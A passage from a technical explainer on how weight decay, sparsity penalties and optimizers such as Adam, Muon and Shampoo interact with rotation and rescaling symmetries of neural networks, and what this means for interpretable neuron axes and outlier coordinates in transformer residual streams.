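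Low rank gives researchers definite directions to study, but it doesn't align them with individual value coordinates. If an attention head's value-output product has only ten large singular values, the corresponding ten input and output directions are properties of the function. The head may still spread them over all 64 or 128 of its value coordinates, and rotating those coordinates changes neither the function nor the penalty.

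### Balanced neurons

ReLU already rules out rotations of an MLP's hidden layer, so weight decay only selects among the rescalings. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have norm 4 and its outgoing weights have norm 1. The weight decay penalty, half the sum of squares, is ½(16 + 1) = 8.5. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both norms 2, which leaves the function unchanged and lowers the penalty to 4. In general, the lowest penalty that rescaling can give a neuron with norms a and b is ab, reached when the rescaled norms are equal.

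Zhao and colleagues describe algorithms that apply this kind of rescaling directly between gradient descent steps. The rescaling improved training speed and test accuracy in the work they survey.

Once every neuron is balanced, the penalty is λ times

‖w₁‖‖v₁‖ + ‖w₂‖‖v₂‖ + …,

where wⱼ and vⱼ are the incoming and outgoing weights of neuron j. This cost is proportional to each neuron's size, measured as the product of its norms, and that can turn neurons off entirely. Suppose that enlarging a neuron from zero reduces the loss at a rate r per unit of size. If r is less than λ, the neuron does best to stay at zero. A cost proportional to the square of the size would be negligible for very small neurons, so every neuron that helped at all would keep some small weight.

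Merging neurons can also lower the balanced cost. Suppose two neurons have the same incoming weights, of norm 1, and outgoing weights (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their total balanced cost is 3 + 4 = 7. A single neuron with the same incoming weights and outgoing weights (3, 4) computes the same function, and its balanced cost is 5. If the two neurons' outgoing weights point in the same direction, merging them leaves the balanced cost unchanged.

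This effect lines up with the neuron axes because of ReLU. In a linear network, the same penalty removes directions from the hidden layer, and the surviving directions can involve every neuron. With ReLU, the network generally can't rotate its hidden layer without changing its output, so the penalty applies to whole neurons. Having fewer active neurons doesn't necessarily make each one easier to interpret, and could even encourage a network to represent several features with one neuron.

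### Gated and smooth activations

A SwiGLU neuron has a gate row g, an up row u and a down column d. Only u and d can trade scale without changing the function, so the smallest cost over equivalent neurons is

½‖g‖² + ‖u‖‖d‖.

For the SwiGLU neuron from earlier, with gate row (1, 0), up row (1, −2) and down weight 2, this penalty is 0.5 + 4.47 = 4.97. The first term comes from the gate and doesn't depend on how much the neuron contributes to the output. If we replace the neuron with two copies that each contribute half as much, the second term stays at 4.47 but the gate term doubles, for a total of 5.47. Weight decay therefore discourages duplicate neurons in a SwiGLU layer, which it doesn't do in an ordinary ReLU layer.

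In ReGLU, scale can shift among all three vectors. The weight decay penalty is smallest when their norms are equal, where it is 1.5 times the 2/3 power of the product of the norms. For the same weights, this minimum is 4.07, compared with 5.13 for two half-strength copies, so the increase from splitting is larger still.

An ordinary GELU neuron has no exact rescaling symmetry, so weight decay trades off the size of its weights against changes to the function it computes. Because GELU is close to ReLU for large inputs, neurons that usually receive such inputs probably still end up roughly balanced.

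### What gradient flow conserves

The balanced network is the cheapest, but training also has to reach it. Without decay, there is a reason it might never do so. If we multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights w by 1 + ε and its outgoing weights v by 1 − ε, the loss L does not change to first order in ε. Therefore

w·∂L/∂w = v·∂L/∂v.

Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, ‖w‖² changes at the rate −2w·∂L/∂w and ‖v‖² at the rate −2v·∂L/∂v. These rates are equal, so the difference ‖w‖² − ‖v‖² stays constant. If a neuron starts with norms 4 and 1, the difference between their squares stays at 15 throughout training, whatever the data. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) compares this to Noether's theorem in physics, which derives conservation laws from symmetries.

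Under gradient flow, a linear pair conserves the whole matrix UᵀU − VᵀV, where U = W₂ and V = W₁ᵀ. In the temperature and humidity network, this matrix has rows (3, 2) and (2, 0). The diagonal entries compare each neuron's outgoing and incoming weights, and the off-diagonal entries compare pairs of neurons. With ReLU, gradient flow conserves only the diagonal, as Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis (2026) explain in *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis*. For 4,096 neurons, that means 4,096 conserved numbers instead of about 8.4 million.

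These conserved numbers come from the stretches, which are also the symmetries that weight decay breaks. Rotations of the hidden layer supply no further numbers of this kind. Decay adds −2λ‖w‖² and −2λ‖v‖² to the two rates above, so the difference D between the squared norms follows

D(t) = e^(−2λt) D(0).

With λ = 0.1, a difference of 15 falls to 5.5 by time 5 and to 2.0 by time 10. For a linear pair, the same formula applies to every entry of the matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues use the formula to prove that the gap between the squared penalty and the nuclear norm closes exponentially, as long as the weights stay bounded. The pressure toward low rank can therefore begin long before training converges. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) describes weight decay as the only restoring force along directions in which a model's predictions do not change.

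Real training takes finite steps, which also disturb the balance. A step with learning rate η adds η² times the squared gradient norm to each squared weight norm, and the two gradient norms usually differ. Kunin and colleagues included this term in their equations, and their predictions nearly perfectly matched 100 epochs of training VGG-16, an image classifier. When decay was strong enough, the differences between squared norms shrank exponentially to zero.

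Other effects can increase or reduce balance. According to *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024), noise from small batches of data can make a conserved quantity grow or shrink, whereas decay always shrinks it. Steps so large that the weights oscillate also break the conservation law. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis show that in the simplest case, a product of two numbers, oscillation along a single direction pushes the two numbers toward equal size but may stop before they are equal.

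This makes it hard to attribute balance in a finished model to decay. Kobayashi and colleagues found that corresponding query and key rows in Llama 2 7B had mostly similar norms, as did corresponding value rows and output columns. That fits their theory, but wide random matrices with the same variance are already close to balanced, and gradient flow would keep them that way without any decay. The experiments that varied the decay are stronger evidence.

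### Penalties that pick axes

The L1 penalty on a weight vector of length 1 is 1 if the vector lies along an axis, but 1.41 if it lies halfway between two axes. With 4,096 coordinates, the penalty on a vector of length 1 with equal entries is 64. The penalty also pulls each weight toward zero with the same force however small the weight is, so many weights end up at exactly zero. Singh notes that entrywise norms of this type are invariant under rotation only when the power is 2.

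An L1 penalty favors particular axes in both the input and output spaces of a weight matrix. Each entry of an MLP's input matrix connects one neuron to one residual-stream coordinate, so if the matrix is sparse, each neuron reads from only a few coordinates. The penalty can therefore make training favor the stream's coordinate axes even if the stream could be rotated without changing the network's function. It does not determine the coordinates' signs, because flipping a sign leaves every weight's absolute value unchanged.

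Unlike the sum of squares, the number of nonzero weights doesn't change when a neuron is rescaled, because zeros stay zero. A rotation preserves the sum of squares but usually turns zeros into nonzero weights, which increases the count.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tested a strict version of this constraint at OpenAI. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every optimizer step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of entries they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, counting the embeddings.

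One reason to use RMSNorm rather than LayerNorm is to keep the special meaning of a zero in the residual stream, which LayerNorm would destroy by subtracting the mean. Folding RMSNorm's gains into the next matrix also leaves the number of nonzero weights unchanged.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or a double closing quote. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still perform it with everything else frozen at its average value. They kept or removed individual neurons, attention coordinates, and reads and writes of single stream coordinates. At equal pretraining loss, the resulting circuits were roughly 16 times smaller in the sparse model than in a dense one.

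The circuit for closing quotes has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to an opening quote of either type. A second is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and the second's to copy its type. The two neurons and two attention coordinates at the center of this circuit together have only 41 connections to the rest of the network.

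In an ordinary attention head, by contrast, individual coordinates are arbitrary. Sparse weights aren't the only cause of the difference, because Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at each location, including the queries, keys and values. That operation acts on coordinates separately, so it breaks the rotation symmetry in the function itself. However, they found that sparser weights increased the kurtosis (a measure of heavy-tailedness) of the residual stream, which suggests that the weight constraint contributes on its own.

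Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The team chose the three circuits it interpreted by hand because they seemed simple. In harder tasks, a concept was often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied a broader test to single weights. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. A weight passed if the rule also held on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled nonzero weights passed reliably.

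The better comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. In the sparse model, 9.6% of nonzero weights had a short description that passed, compared with 1.5% in the dense model. Sparse training evidently makes the existing axes more meaningful, though most of the sparse model's nonzero weights still had no such description.

### AdamW and the largest weight

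Most language models are trained with AdamW, which combines Adam with weight decay. It subtracts ηλθ directly from each weight θ, instead of adding the penalty's gradient to the gradient that Adam rescales. This subtraction shrinks all weights by the same fraction, so it commutes with rotations, but Adam's step does not.

When gradients are steady, Adam moves each weight by about η per step, regardless of gradient size. Suppose λ = 0.1 and η = 0.001. Decay moves a weight of 12 inward by 0.0012 per step, which is more than Adam can move it outward, so the weight shrinks. For a weight of 8, decay is only 0.0008 per step, so Adam can still move it outward. The two balance at a weight of 10, which is 1/λ.

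Gould and Tanaka (2024), in *Continuous-Time Analysis of Adaptive Optimization and Normalization*, give an equation that expresses the same idea. For small learning rates it reduces to

λθ + θ′ = −u,

where θ′ is the rate of change of the weights and u is Adam's rescaled gradient. Each weight moves toward −u/λ, and every coordinate of u is bounded under standard settings.

Xie and Li (2024) prove in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if AdamW, trained on the full dataset at every step, converges under standard conditions on its settings, the final weights satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with no weight larger than 1/λ in absolute value. Each weight either has zero gradient or sits at ±1/λ, where moving it further from zero would still lower the loss.

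AdamW's allowed region is a cube aligned with the coordinate axes, so training depends on the choice of axes even though the decay step does not. Unlike L1, the cube doesn't encourage sparse weights. If each weight's magnitude is limited to 10, a vector of length 12 along one axis breaks the limit, but a vector of the same length halfway between two axes satisfies it because its two nonzero entries are about 8.5.

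Weights in language models are typically much smaller than 10, and noisy gradients make Adam's average step smaller than in the limiting case. Under simplifying assumptions, Kobayashi and colleagues show that AdamW instead settles where an ordinary squared penalty of a different strength would, and their AdamW experiments showed the predicted fall in rank. The cube constraint probably better describes long training with little noise.

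Xie and Li's argument also works for other update rules. If the optimizer takes steps of fixed Euclidean length in the direction of the gradient, the same decay confines the weights to a Euclidean ball, which is unchanged by rotations of the basis.

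## Optimizers: which update rules depend on the coordinate axes

AdamW's cube and the Euclidean ball differ only because of the update rule, since the loss and the weight decay are the same. In an MLP's hidden layer, the activation function already singles out the axes. The update rule matters more in an attention head or the residual stream, where rotating the coordinate axes often leaves the network's function unchanged and only training can single out an axis.

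### Gradient descent

Suppose a rotation R of the weights leaves the loss unchanged, so that L(Rθ) = L(θ) for all θ. The proof that gradient descent is equivariant to R takes two lines. Differentiating L(Rθ) = L(θ) gives the first, because Rᵀ is the inverse of R, and the second follows from it:

∇L(Rθ) = R∇L(θ)

Rθ − η∇L(Rθ) = R(θ − η∇L(θ))

So a step from the rotated weights ends at the rotated version of the point where the original step ends. The same holds for every later step if both runs use the same data in the same order. Momentum doesn't change this, because it adds up past gradients that have all been rotated by R.

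### Adam

Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It changes the weight in proportion to the first average divided by the square root of the second, with a tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero. At the first step, each average contains a single gradient g, so this ratio is about g/|g|, which is 1 or −1.

For the gradient (3, 1), Adam's first step is therefore about (1, 1), ignoring the learning rate and the minus sign. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient has coordinates (2.83, −1.41), and Adam's step is (1, −1). Converted back to the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), so the second weight doesn't move, whereas running Adam in the original axes moves both weights equally.

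Adam is equivariant to permutations, since reordering the weights reorders their squared gradients in the same way. It is also equivariant to sign flips, because squaring removes the sign from the denominator while the numerator keeps it. Adam therefore respects the permutation symmetry of a GELU layer and the sign-flip symmetry of a tanh layer. It is not equivariant to more general rotations, even when they leave the network's function unchanged.

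### Which update rules respect rotations

Singh works out which rules pass. Take a linear pair of matrices with product UVᵀ, where rotating the hidden layer replaces U by UQ and V by VQ. The gradient G of either factor then becomes GQ. Singh proves that a rule using only the current gradient is equivariant exactly when the update has the form

H(GGᵀ)G

for some matrix-valued function H. The entries of GGᵀ are the dot products between the rows of G, which a rotation preserves. So each row of the update must be a weighted sum of the gradient's rows, with weights that depend only on the rows' lengths and the angles between them.

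Such a rule is equivariant because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ. Singh adapts the converse from a 2021 result by Villar and colleagues. First, if no row of G has a component along some direction, reflecting that direction leaves G unchanged. By equivariance, the reflection must also leave the update unchanged, so the update has no component along that direction either. Its rows are therefore linear combinations of the rows of G. Second, any two gradients with the same GGᵀ are rotations of each other, so the coefficients in those combinations can depend only on GGᵀ.

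An update rule that applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each entry of the gradient cannot be equivariant to rotations. Rotation leaves a zero gradient unchanged, so equivariance requires its update to be zero, which means φ(0) = 0. The update for a gradient row (x, 0) is therefore (φ(x), 0). Rotating the row by an angle t changes its first entry to x·cos t, so equivariance requires φ(x·cos t) = φ(x)·cos t. Since cos t takes every value between −1 and 1, φ must be linear.

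This rules out the first steps of several popular optimizers. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the averaged gradient in the numerator. Signum uses only the sign of each entry of the momentum, and Lion uses the sign of a mixture of gradient and momentum. Adafactor stores only row and column averages of the squared gradients, so the argument about φ doesn't cover it directly, but Singh shows with a two-by-two example that it fails as well.

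Four kinds of optimizer have update rules that do not depend on the coordinate axes, including gradient descent, with or without momentum, and scalar-Adam. Scalar-Adam is a version of Adam that divides every weight's step by the same number. That number is computed from the average squared gradient over all weights, which depends only on the gradient's length.

Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It factors the momentum matrix M into a rotation, a diagonal matrix of singular values and a second rotation, then sets the nonzero singular values to 1. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, write the result as (MMᵀ)^(−1/2)M, which matches Singh's form with momentum in place of the gradient. In practice, Muon approximates this result by applying a matrix polynomial several times. Both the exact result and the approximation commute with rotations.

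Shampoo accumulates two matrices over training, L = ΣGGᵀ and R = ΣGᵀG, and takes the step

(L + λI)^(−1/4) G (R + λI)^(−1/4),

where λ is a damping constant. A rotation of the hidden layer leaves L unchanged and turns R into QᵀRQ, so the step becomes the original step times Q.

The table applies these rules to the gradient (3, 1), treated as a matrix with one row. It leaves out constant factors.

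| Update rule | First step in the original axes | First step in axes turned 45°, then turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Scalar-Adam | (1.34, 0.45) | (1.34, 0.45) |
| Muon, Shampoo without damping | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion, Adafactor | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

For many optimizers, a quicker test is to check whether rotation changes the norm that measures a step's size. These optimizers approximate steepest descent, which picks the step that lowers the loss fastest among all steps up to a given size. If size means ordinary length, the allowed steps fill a ball and the best one points along the negative gradient. If size means the largest absolute entry, the allowed steps in two dimensions fill a square, and when the negative gradient is (3, 1), the best step is the corner (1, 1). Singh proves that steepest descent is equivariant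 if the norm doesn't change under rotation, provided any ties are broken in an equivariant way. Rotation doesn't change the sum of squares or the largest singular value, which is Muon's norm, but it can change the largest entry, which corresponds to Adam.

Muon normally updates only the weight matrices inside the network, while Adam updates the embeddings and biases. This split doesn't affect rotations within an attention head. But rotating the residual stream also rotates every embedding, so the combined update rule still depends on the stream's axes.

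### Nine optimizers on the same problem

Singh tested whether equivariance affects what an optimizer learns by running all nine optimizers on a problem with a known answer. The task was to recover a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from 462 random linear measurements, using a product of two 40 × 40 factors initialized close to zero. Infinitely many matrices fit the measurements, including many of much higher rank, so the optimizer determines which one training finds.

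The recovery error below is the recovered matrix's distance from the true matrix, divided by the size of the true matrix. Effective rank measures how widely the singular values are spread. The figures are averages over three seeds.

| Optimizer | Equivariant to rotations | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.00 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.13 | 4.5 |
| Scalar-Adam | Yes | 0.20 | 5.4 |
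| Shampoo | Yes | 0.29 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.42 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.45 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.53 | 12.8 |
| Adafactor | No | 0.54 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.57 | 14.4 |

The two groups don't overlap for any seed, but the comparison uses the learning rate that gave each optimizer its best recovery. With the rate that fitted the data fastest, Muon's error was 0.91. Adam's error is less sensitive to the learning rate, staying between 0.56 and 0.58 over a 100-fold range.

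The separation also weakened in larger problems. With matrices of up to 256 × 256 and twice as many training steps, signum recovered the answer almost exactly despite failing the test, and Shampoo with fixed damping did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Singh also built an equivariant rule whose error was 0.61, so keeping the axes from influencing the answer doesn't guarantee a good one.

### How much of Adam's error comes from the axes

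Unlike scalar-Adam, Adam gives different weights different step sizes and assigns those step sizes along fixed axes. Singh first varied these two properties together with a rule called Adam-p, whose denominator is Adam's raised to the power p times scalar-Adam's raised to the power 1 − p. As p went from 1 (Adam) to 0 (scalar-Adam), the recovery error fell steadily from 0.570 to 0.201.

A second experiment separated the effect of broken symmetry from the effect of unequal step sizes. Singh averaged Adam's squared gradients over each row of a factor, so each row had its own step size, shared by all its entries. Rotating the hidden layer mixes entries within a row without changing the row's length, so this rule is equivariant. Its error was 0.461, which closed about 30% of the gap between Adam and scalar-Adam. The broken symmetry therefore accounts for about 30% of Adam's extra error, and unequal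 step sizes account for the rest. For effective rank, row averaging closed about 60% of the gap.

When gradient descent starts near zero, each singular direction grows at a rate proportional to its current size, so the largest directions are fitted first and the model can match the data before the small ones have grown. Adam's unequal step sizes weaken this ordering because weights with small gradients get relatively large steps. They also make Adam faster. Scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps as Adam to fit the measurements.

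The axes still matter for Adam when the learning rate is small. Singh also trained factored models to fill in missing entries of satellite and aerial images, stored as matrices with one row per pixel and one column per wavelength band. As the learning rate shrank, scalar-Adam's solution approached gradient descent's. But the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's remained hundreds to thousands of times the distance between the solutions of two gradient descent runs with different learning rates.

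### Twin transformers

Singh trained pairs of transformers to show that Adam makes a model and its rotated copy diverge. The main test used a two-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 47. Singh rotated each head's query and key matrices together in one copy, so both copies computed the same function at the start. One of several controls was a pair with no rotation whose weights differed by random noise of size 10⁻⁷, to show how far tiny numerical differences would grow on their own.

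After one step of Adam, the outputs of the rotated pair differed by about 0.4%, compared with about 0.00003% for the noise pair. By the end of training, the rotated pair's query-key products differed by 56%, so their heads differed by more than a rotation. With Scalar-Adam, as with gradient descent, the rotated pair stayed together up to rounding error. Muon's rotated pair drifted apart later, but its noise pair drifted by nearly the same amount, which suggests numerical instability rather than a dependence on the axes.

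The twins trained with Adam performed almost equally well. Their validation accuracies differed by at most 0.23 percentage points, and in a similar test on text their losses were 1.579 and 1.585. The difference was more visible when Singh averaged the weights of two text models. Averaging raised the loss by 0.052, even with one twin's heads rotated to match the other's as closely as possible, but it did not raise the loss for twins trained with equivariant optimizers.

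These experiments show that a head's coordinates affect which function Adam learns. They don't show whether any single query coordinate has a recognizable role.

### Training in rotated axes

If Adam depends on the axes, the standard ones might be unusually good or bad for it. Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* by rotating the coordinates Adam uses without changing the network. At each step, they computed the gradient, rotated it, used Adam to compute an update from the rotated gradient, and rotated that update back before applying it to the weights. Gradient descent would be unaffected, because the two rotations cancel.

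Randomly rotating all the weights together slowed Adam's training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%. It made little difference to ResNet-50, a convolutional network for which Adam has no particular advantage over gradient descent. So Adam trains better in the standard axes than in random ones, at least for transformers.

The harm depended on which weights the rotation mixed. Rotating each layer separately did less harm than rotating all the weights together. Mixing only the incoming weights of a single neuron did no noticeable harm, and GPT-2 trained slightly faster that way. But mixing the weights that lead from one input coordinate to different neurons slowed training.

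Rotating the hidden layer of a linear network mixes weights in both of these ways. It mixes the weights entering each output in W₂ and the weights from each input to different hidden neurons in W₁. The results suggest that mixing weights across neurons affects Adam more, probably because different neurons need different step sizes. This would also explain why one step size per neuron is often enough.

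Random rotations make Adam's running averages of squared gradients more alike. Each rotated coordinate mixes many original weights, so extreme values average out and Adam uses similar step sizes everywhere. Maes and colleagues link Adam's slower training under rotation to this loss of variation, but they didn't find a complete explanation. Proofs about Adam often assume a limit on the largest entry of the gradient. In a trained GPT-2, a global rotation reduced that entry from 0.883 to 0.015, which should have made training easier according to those proofs, but training became slower.

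Adam can train a network faster in axes other than the network's own coordinates. Maes and colleagues factored each layer's gradient into singular vectors and singular values, and ran Adam in the axes given by the singular vectors, which they updated every 200 steps. GPT-2 trained faster in these axes than in its own coordinates.

The optimizer SOAP uses a related idea and, as Shirodkar describes, runs Adam along the eigenvectors of Shampoo's two accumulated matrices. After one step these are the singular vectors of the gradient, and later they summarize many gradients. If we rotate a layer, the eigenvectors rotate with it, so the gradient's coordinates along them change only in order and sign, and Adam's update changes to match. SOAP therefore respects rotations, as long as the eigenvalues are distinct so that the eigenvectors are well defined. Its central step treats each coordinate separately,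 but such a step breaks the symmetry only if its axes stay fixed when the layer rotates.

### How the axes affect the solution

The coordinate axes can still affect the weights at the end of training, as a regression problem with two weights shows. The only training example has input (3, 1) and target output 1, so many pairs of weights fit it. Qu and colleagues prove that sign descent, a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient entry, finds the solution with the smallest maximum weight if it starts from zero and its steps shrink slowly enough. Here that solution is (0.25, 0.25), whereas Muon finds (0.3, 0.1), which points in the same direction as the input.

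If we rotate the input by 45 degrees, run sign descent, and rotate the solution back, the weights are (0.33, 0). Muon's solution is still (0.3, 0.1). Sign descent spreads the weight evenly over both inputs when run in the original axes, but puts it all on one input when run in the rotated axes. So an optimizer that depends on the axes doesn't necessarily produce neurons that each depend on one input.

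In a slightly larger problem, a small rotation of the data reverses which optimizer does better. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) trained a two-layer ReLU network to separate two classes of points in the plane. One class formed two clusters and the other formed a single cluster between them, shifted to the side, so the best boundary was bent. Earlier work had found that Adam learned a bent boundary on these data, while gradient descent learned a straight one.

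When the data was rotated by less than 6 degrees, Adam, like gradient descent, learned a straight boundary, but Adam's was further from the best one. DePavia and colleagues prove a version of this for sign descent. Unless a gradient entry is exactly zero, sign descent can move a neuron's two incoming weights only along a diagonal. In the rotated problem, it ends with the boundary x₁ = −x₂, which is perpendicular to one of the diagonals. When they chose the optimizer's axes from the average outer product of the gradient with itself, the network learned the bent boundary again at every angle they tried. They say the same kind of analysis covers SOAP and Shampoo.

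This result can be reconciled with the finding that rotating a neuron's incoming weights does no harm, even though rotating the data has the same effect as rotating those weights. Maes and colleagues measured how fast large networks train, whereas DePavia and colleagues examined which boundary a small network learns. Two networks can reach similar losses equally fast and still compute different functions, as Singh's twins did. Being restricted to diagonals is also a much tighter constraint with two inputs than with thousands.

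Differences between optimizers also show up in language models after pretraining. Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-parameter models, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers. Fine-tuning reduced the Adam-trained model's perplexity to 71.0% of its original value with Adam and 71.9% with Muon. For the Muon-trained model, it reduced perplexity to 73.9% with Adam and 71.6% with Muon. The researchers attribute the smaller reductions after switching optimizers to the different structure that each optimizer gives the weights, but the differences are small and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the axes.

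### Gradient descent fails under rescaling

The proof for gradient descent relied on Rᵀ being the inverse of R, which is true of rotations but not of rescalings. When we rescale a ReLU neuron by c, the gradient of its incoming weights shrinks by a factor of c, and the same is true of a SwiGLU up row. The incoming step would have to become c times larger to keep the original and rescaled networks equivalent. Gradient descent makes it c times smaller, so the step is wrong by a factor of c². Adam's step is largely independent of the gradient's size, so it stays the same and is wrong by a factor of c.

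In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim (2026) illustrates this with the function ab and the loss (ab)²/2. The starting points (1, 1) and (4, 0.25) both have product 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, Adam's first step moves the first point to (0.9, 0.9), with product 0.81, and the second to (3.9, 0.15), with product 0.585. Gradient descent also moves the first point to (0.9, 0.9), but it moves the second to (3.975, −0.15), with product about −0.6.

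Kim proves that the failure is general. Suppose an optimizer updates each weight matrix using only that matrix's own gradients, apart from weight decay. To respect rescaling, it must multiply the update by c when the gradients are divided by c. Standard optimizers instead divide the update by c or leave it unchanged, so gradient descent, Adam, Lion and undamped Shampoo all fail. The argument also applies to Muon, whose update has the same size regardless of the gradient's size. AdamW could respect rescaling only if the learning rate, the weight decay and the small constant in the denominator were all adjusted for each weight to match the rescaling.

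Rescaling the weights of a trained transformer can make further training much less effective. Kim trained a model with 124 million parameters for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer, and rescaled pairs of matrices by factors that grew with depth, including the query and key matrices, the value and output matrices, and the up and down matrices of SwiGLU. The rescaling changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after 5,000 more steps the rescaled model had a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for an unmodified copy. Setting the two matrices in each pair to equal norms at regular intervals brought the perplexity back to 20.85.

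Lion was much more sensitive. In a 101-million-parameter model, rescaling the matrices before training raised the final perplexity from 24.15 to 58.32, and regular rebalancing lowered it to 23.86. When Kim did not rescale the matrices first, rebalancing made almost no difference. Ordinary training can also produce some imbalance. In Pythia 410M, the norms of the query and key matrices drifted apart by a factor of up to about 6 in deep layers.

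For interpretation, failing under rescaling is less serious than failing under rotation, because rescaling changes how fast a neuron learns relative to others but never mixes neurons. Rescaling can still distort rankings by raw gradient size, and the effects in practice can be large. Kim proved this distortion for SwiGLU neurons and, in the same study, pruned 22 attention heads from each of two equivalent versions of a sentiment classifier, choosing the heads by gradient size. The selections differed in four heads, and the pruned models were 50.9% and 94.8% accurate.

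### Matching the optimizer to the layer

Lau and Su propose giving each type of weight matrix an update rule that respects the matrix's symmetries. Their scheme uses Muon-like updates for ordinary linear and attention matrices and other rules for the rest.

| Weight matrix | Changes the update should respect | Proposed update |
|---|---|---|
| Attention and ordinary linear layers | Rotations of the input and output coordinates | Change only the singular values, as Muon does |
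| Embeddings | Reordering words, rotating the stream | Rescale each word's row by its length, apply a one-sided form of Muon, or combine the two |
| SwiGLU matrices | Reordering neurons, rotating the stream | As for embeddings, with one row per neuron |
| Output matrix that produces the logits | As for embeddings, plus adding the same vector to every row | As for embeddings, with the average row removed |
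| Router that assigns tokens to expert MLPs | Reordering experts, adding the same vector to every row | As for the output matrix, with one row per expert |

The rows for SwiGLU and embeddings are the most relevant to individual neurons. Rescaling a neuron's row by its length gives that neuron its own step size, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the length. Such a rule therefore depends on the neuron axes, as the activation function does, but not on the stream's coordinates. Adam depends on both sets of axes, and Muon depends on neither. Muon still respects permutations of the neurons in an MLP layer, because permutations are rotations (counting reflections), but anything that singles out individual neurons must then come from the activation function or another part of training.

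Lau and Su tested their scheme by pretraining several language models, including ones in the style of Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B. Replacing AdamW with the matched rules on embeddings and output matrices lowered the final validation loss each time, though the improvement was modest in the smaller model. In models with expert MLPs, matched updates for the router also spread tokens more evenly among experts. They don't claim that equivariant optimizers are better in every setting.

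To respect rescalings as well, Shirodkar's method splits each gradient into a part that moves the weights along a symmetry, without changing the function, and a part that changes the function. It then computes step sizes for the two parts separately. In a 12-layer language model that Shirodkar deliberately trained for too long, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67 with this method and 5.88 with AdamW. Shirodkar also built a version based on Muon. This version handles the rotations of attention heads exactly but leaves out the rescalings, because setting all singular values to 1 discards the scale information needed to handle them.

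## Outlier coordinates in the residual stream and what causes them

Adam's dependence on the axes seems to make a few coordinates of the residual stream grow far larger than the rest in ordinary language models. In the models Tim Dettmers examined, these coordinates were up to 20 times as large as the others. Elhage and colleagues began their experiments on rotated transformers to find out what causes these outliers.

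The outliers are puzzling because the functions that most models compute treat all directions in the stream alike. If training did too, a strong feature would lie along a random direction, and each of the stream's d coordinates would receive about 1/√d of its size. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature of length 100 would add about 2.8 to a typical coordinate. If a single coordinate is near 100 instead, some part of training must have aligned the feature with that coordinate's axis.

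### Measuring outliers with kurtosis

The usual measure is kurtosis. For a set of values x with mean μ, it is

mean of (x − μ)⁴ ÷ (mean of (x − μ)²)².

Kurtosis is very sensitive to extreme values because it uses the fourth power of each coordinate's deviation from the mean. Elhage and colleagues compute it over the coordinates of each token's vector, then average over tokens. They expect a value of 3 if there is no privileged basis. Drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector gives a random direction. So if each feature points in a random direction, its contributions to the coordinates look Gaussian, and so does the sum over all features. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3 whatever its variance.

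Other researchers use different versions of kurtosis. Excess kurtosis subtracts 3, so a Gaussian has a value of 0. He et al. compute each coordinate's root-mean-square size over many tokens, then divide the mean fourth power of these sizes by the square of their mean square. Their measure has a minimum of 1, reached when all the sizes are equal.

The table applies all three to an invented stream with 1,000 coordinates, whose ordinary values are Gaussian with variance 1.

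| Stream | Kurtosis | Excess kurtosis | He and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outlier | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One coordinate is 100 on every token | 825 | 822 | 827 |
| One coordinate is 100 on one token in 100 | 11.2 | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| One coordinate is 100 on every token, in randomly rotated axes | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |

The choice of version matters little for a strong outlier but a great deal near the baseline. A value of 3 is unremarkable on the first scale and a sign of mild outliers on the second. On the third, it could still come from a random rotation. All three versions have a maximum close to the number of coordinates, so a wider model can score higher with the same kind of outlier.

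A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the basis is privileged. But as Elhage and colleagues point out, a privileged basis doesn't always produce high kurtosis, because features aligned with the axes could themselves have Gaussian values.

### Blaming Adam by elimination

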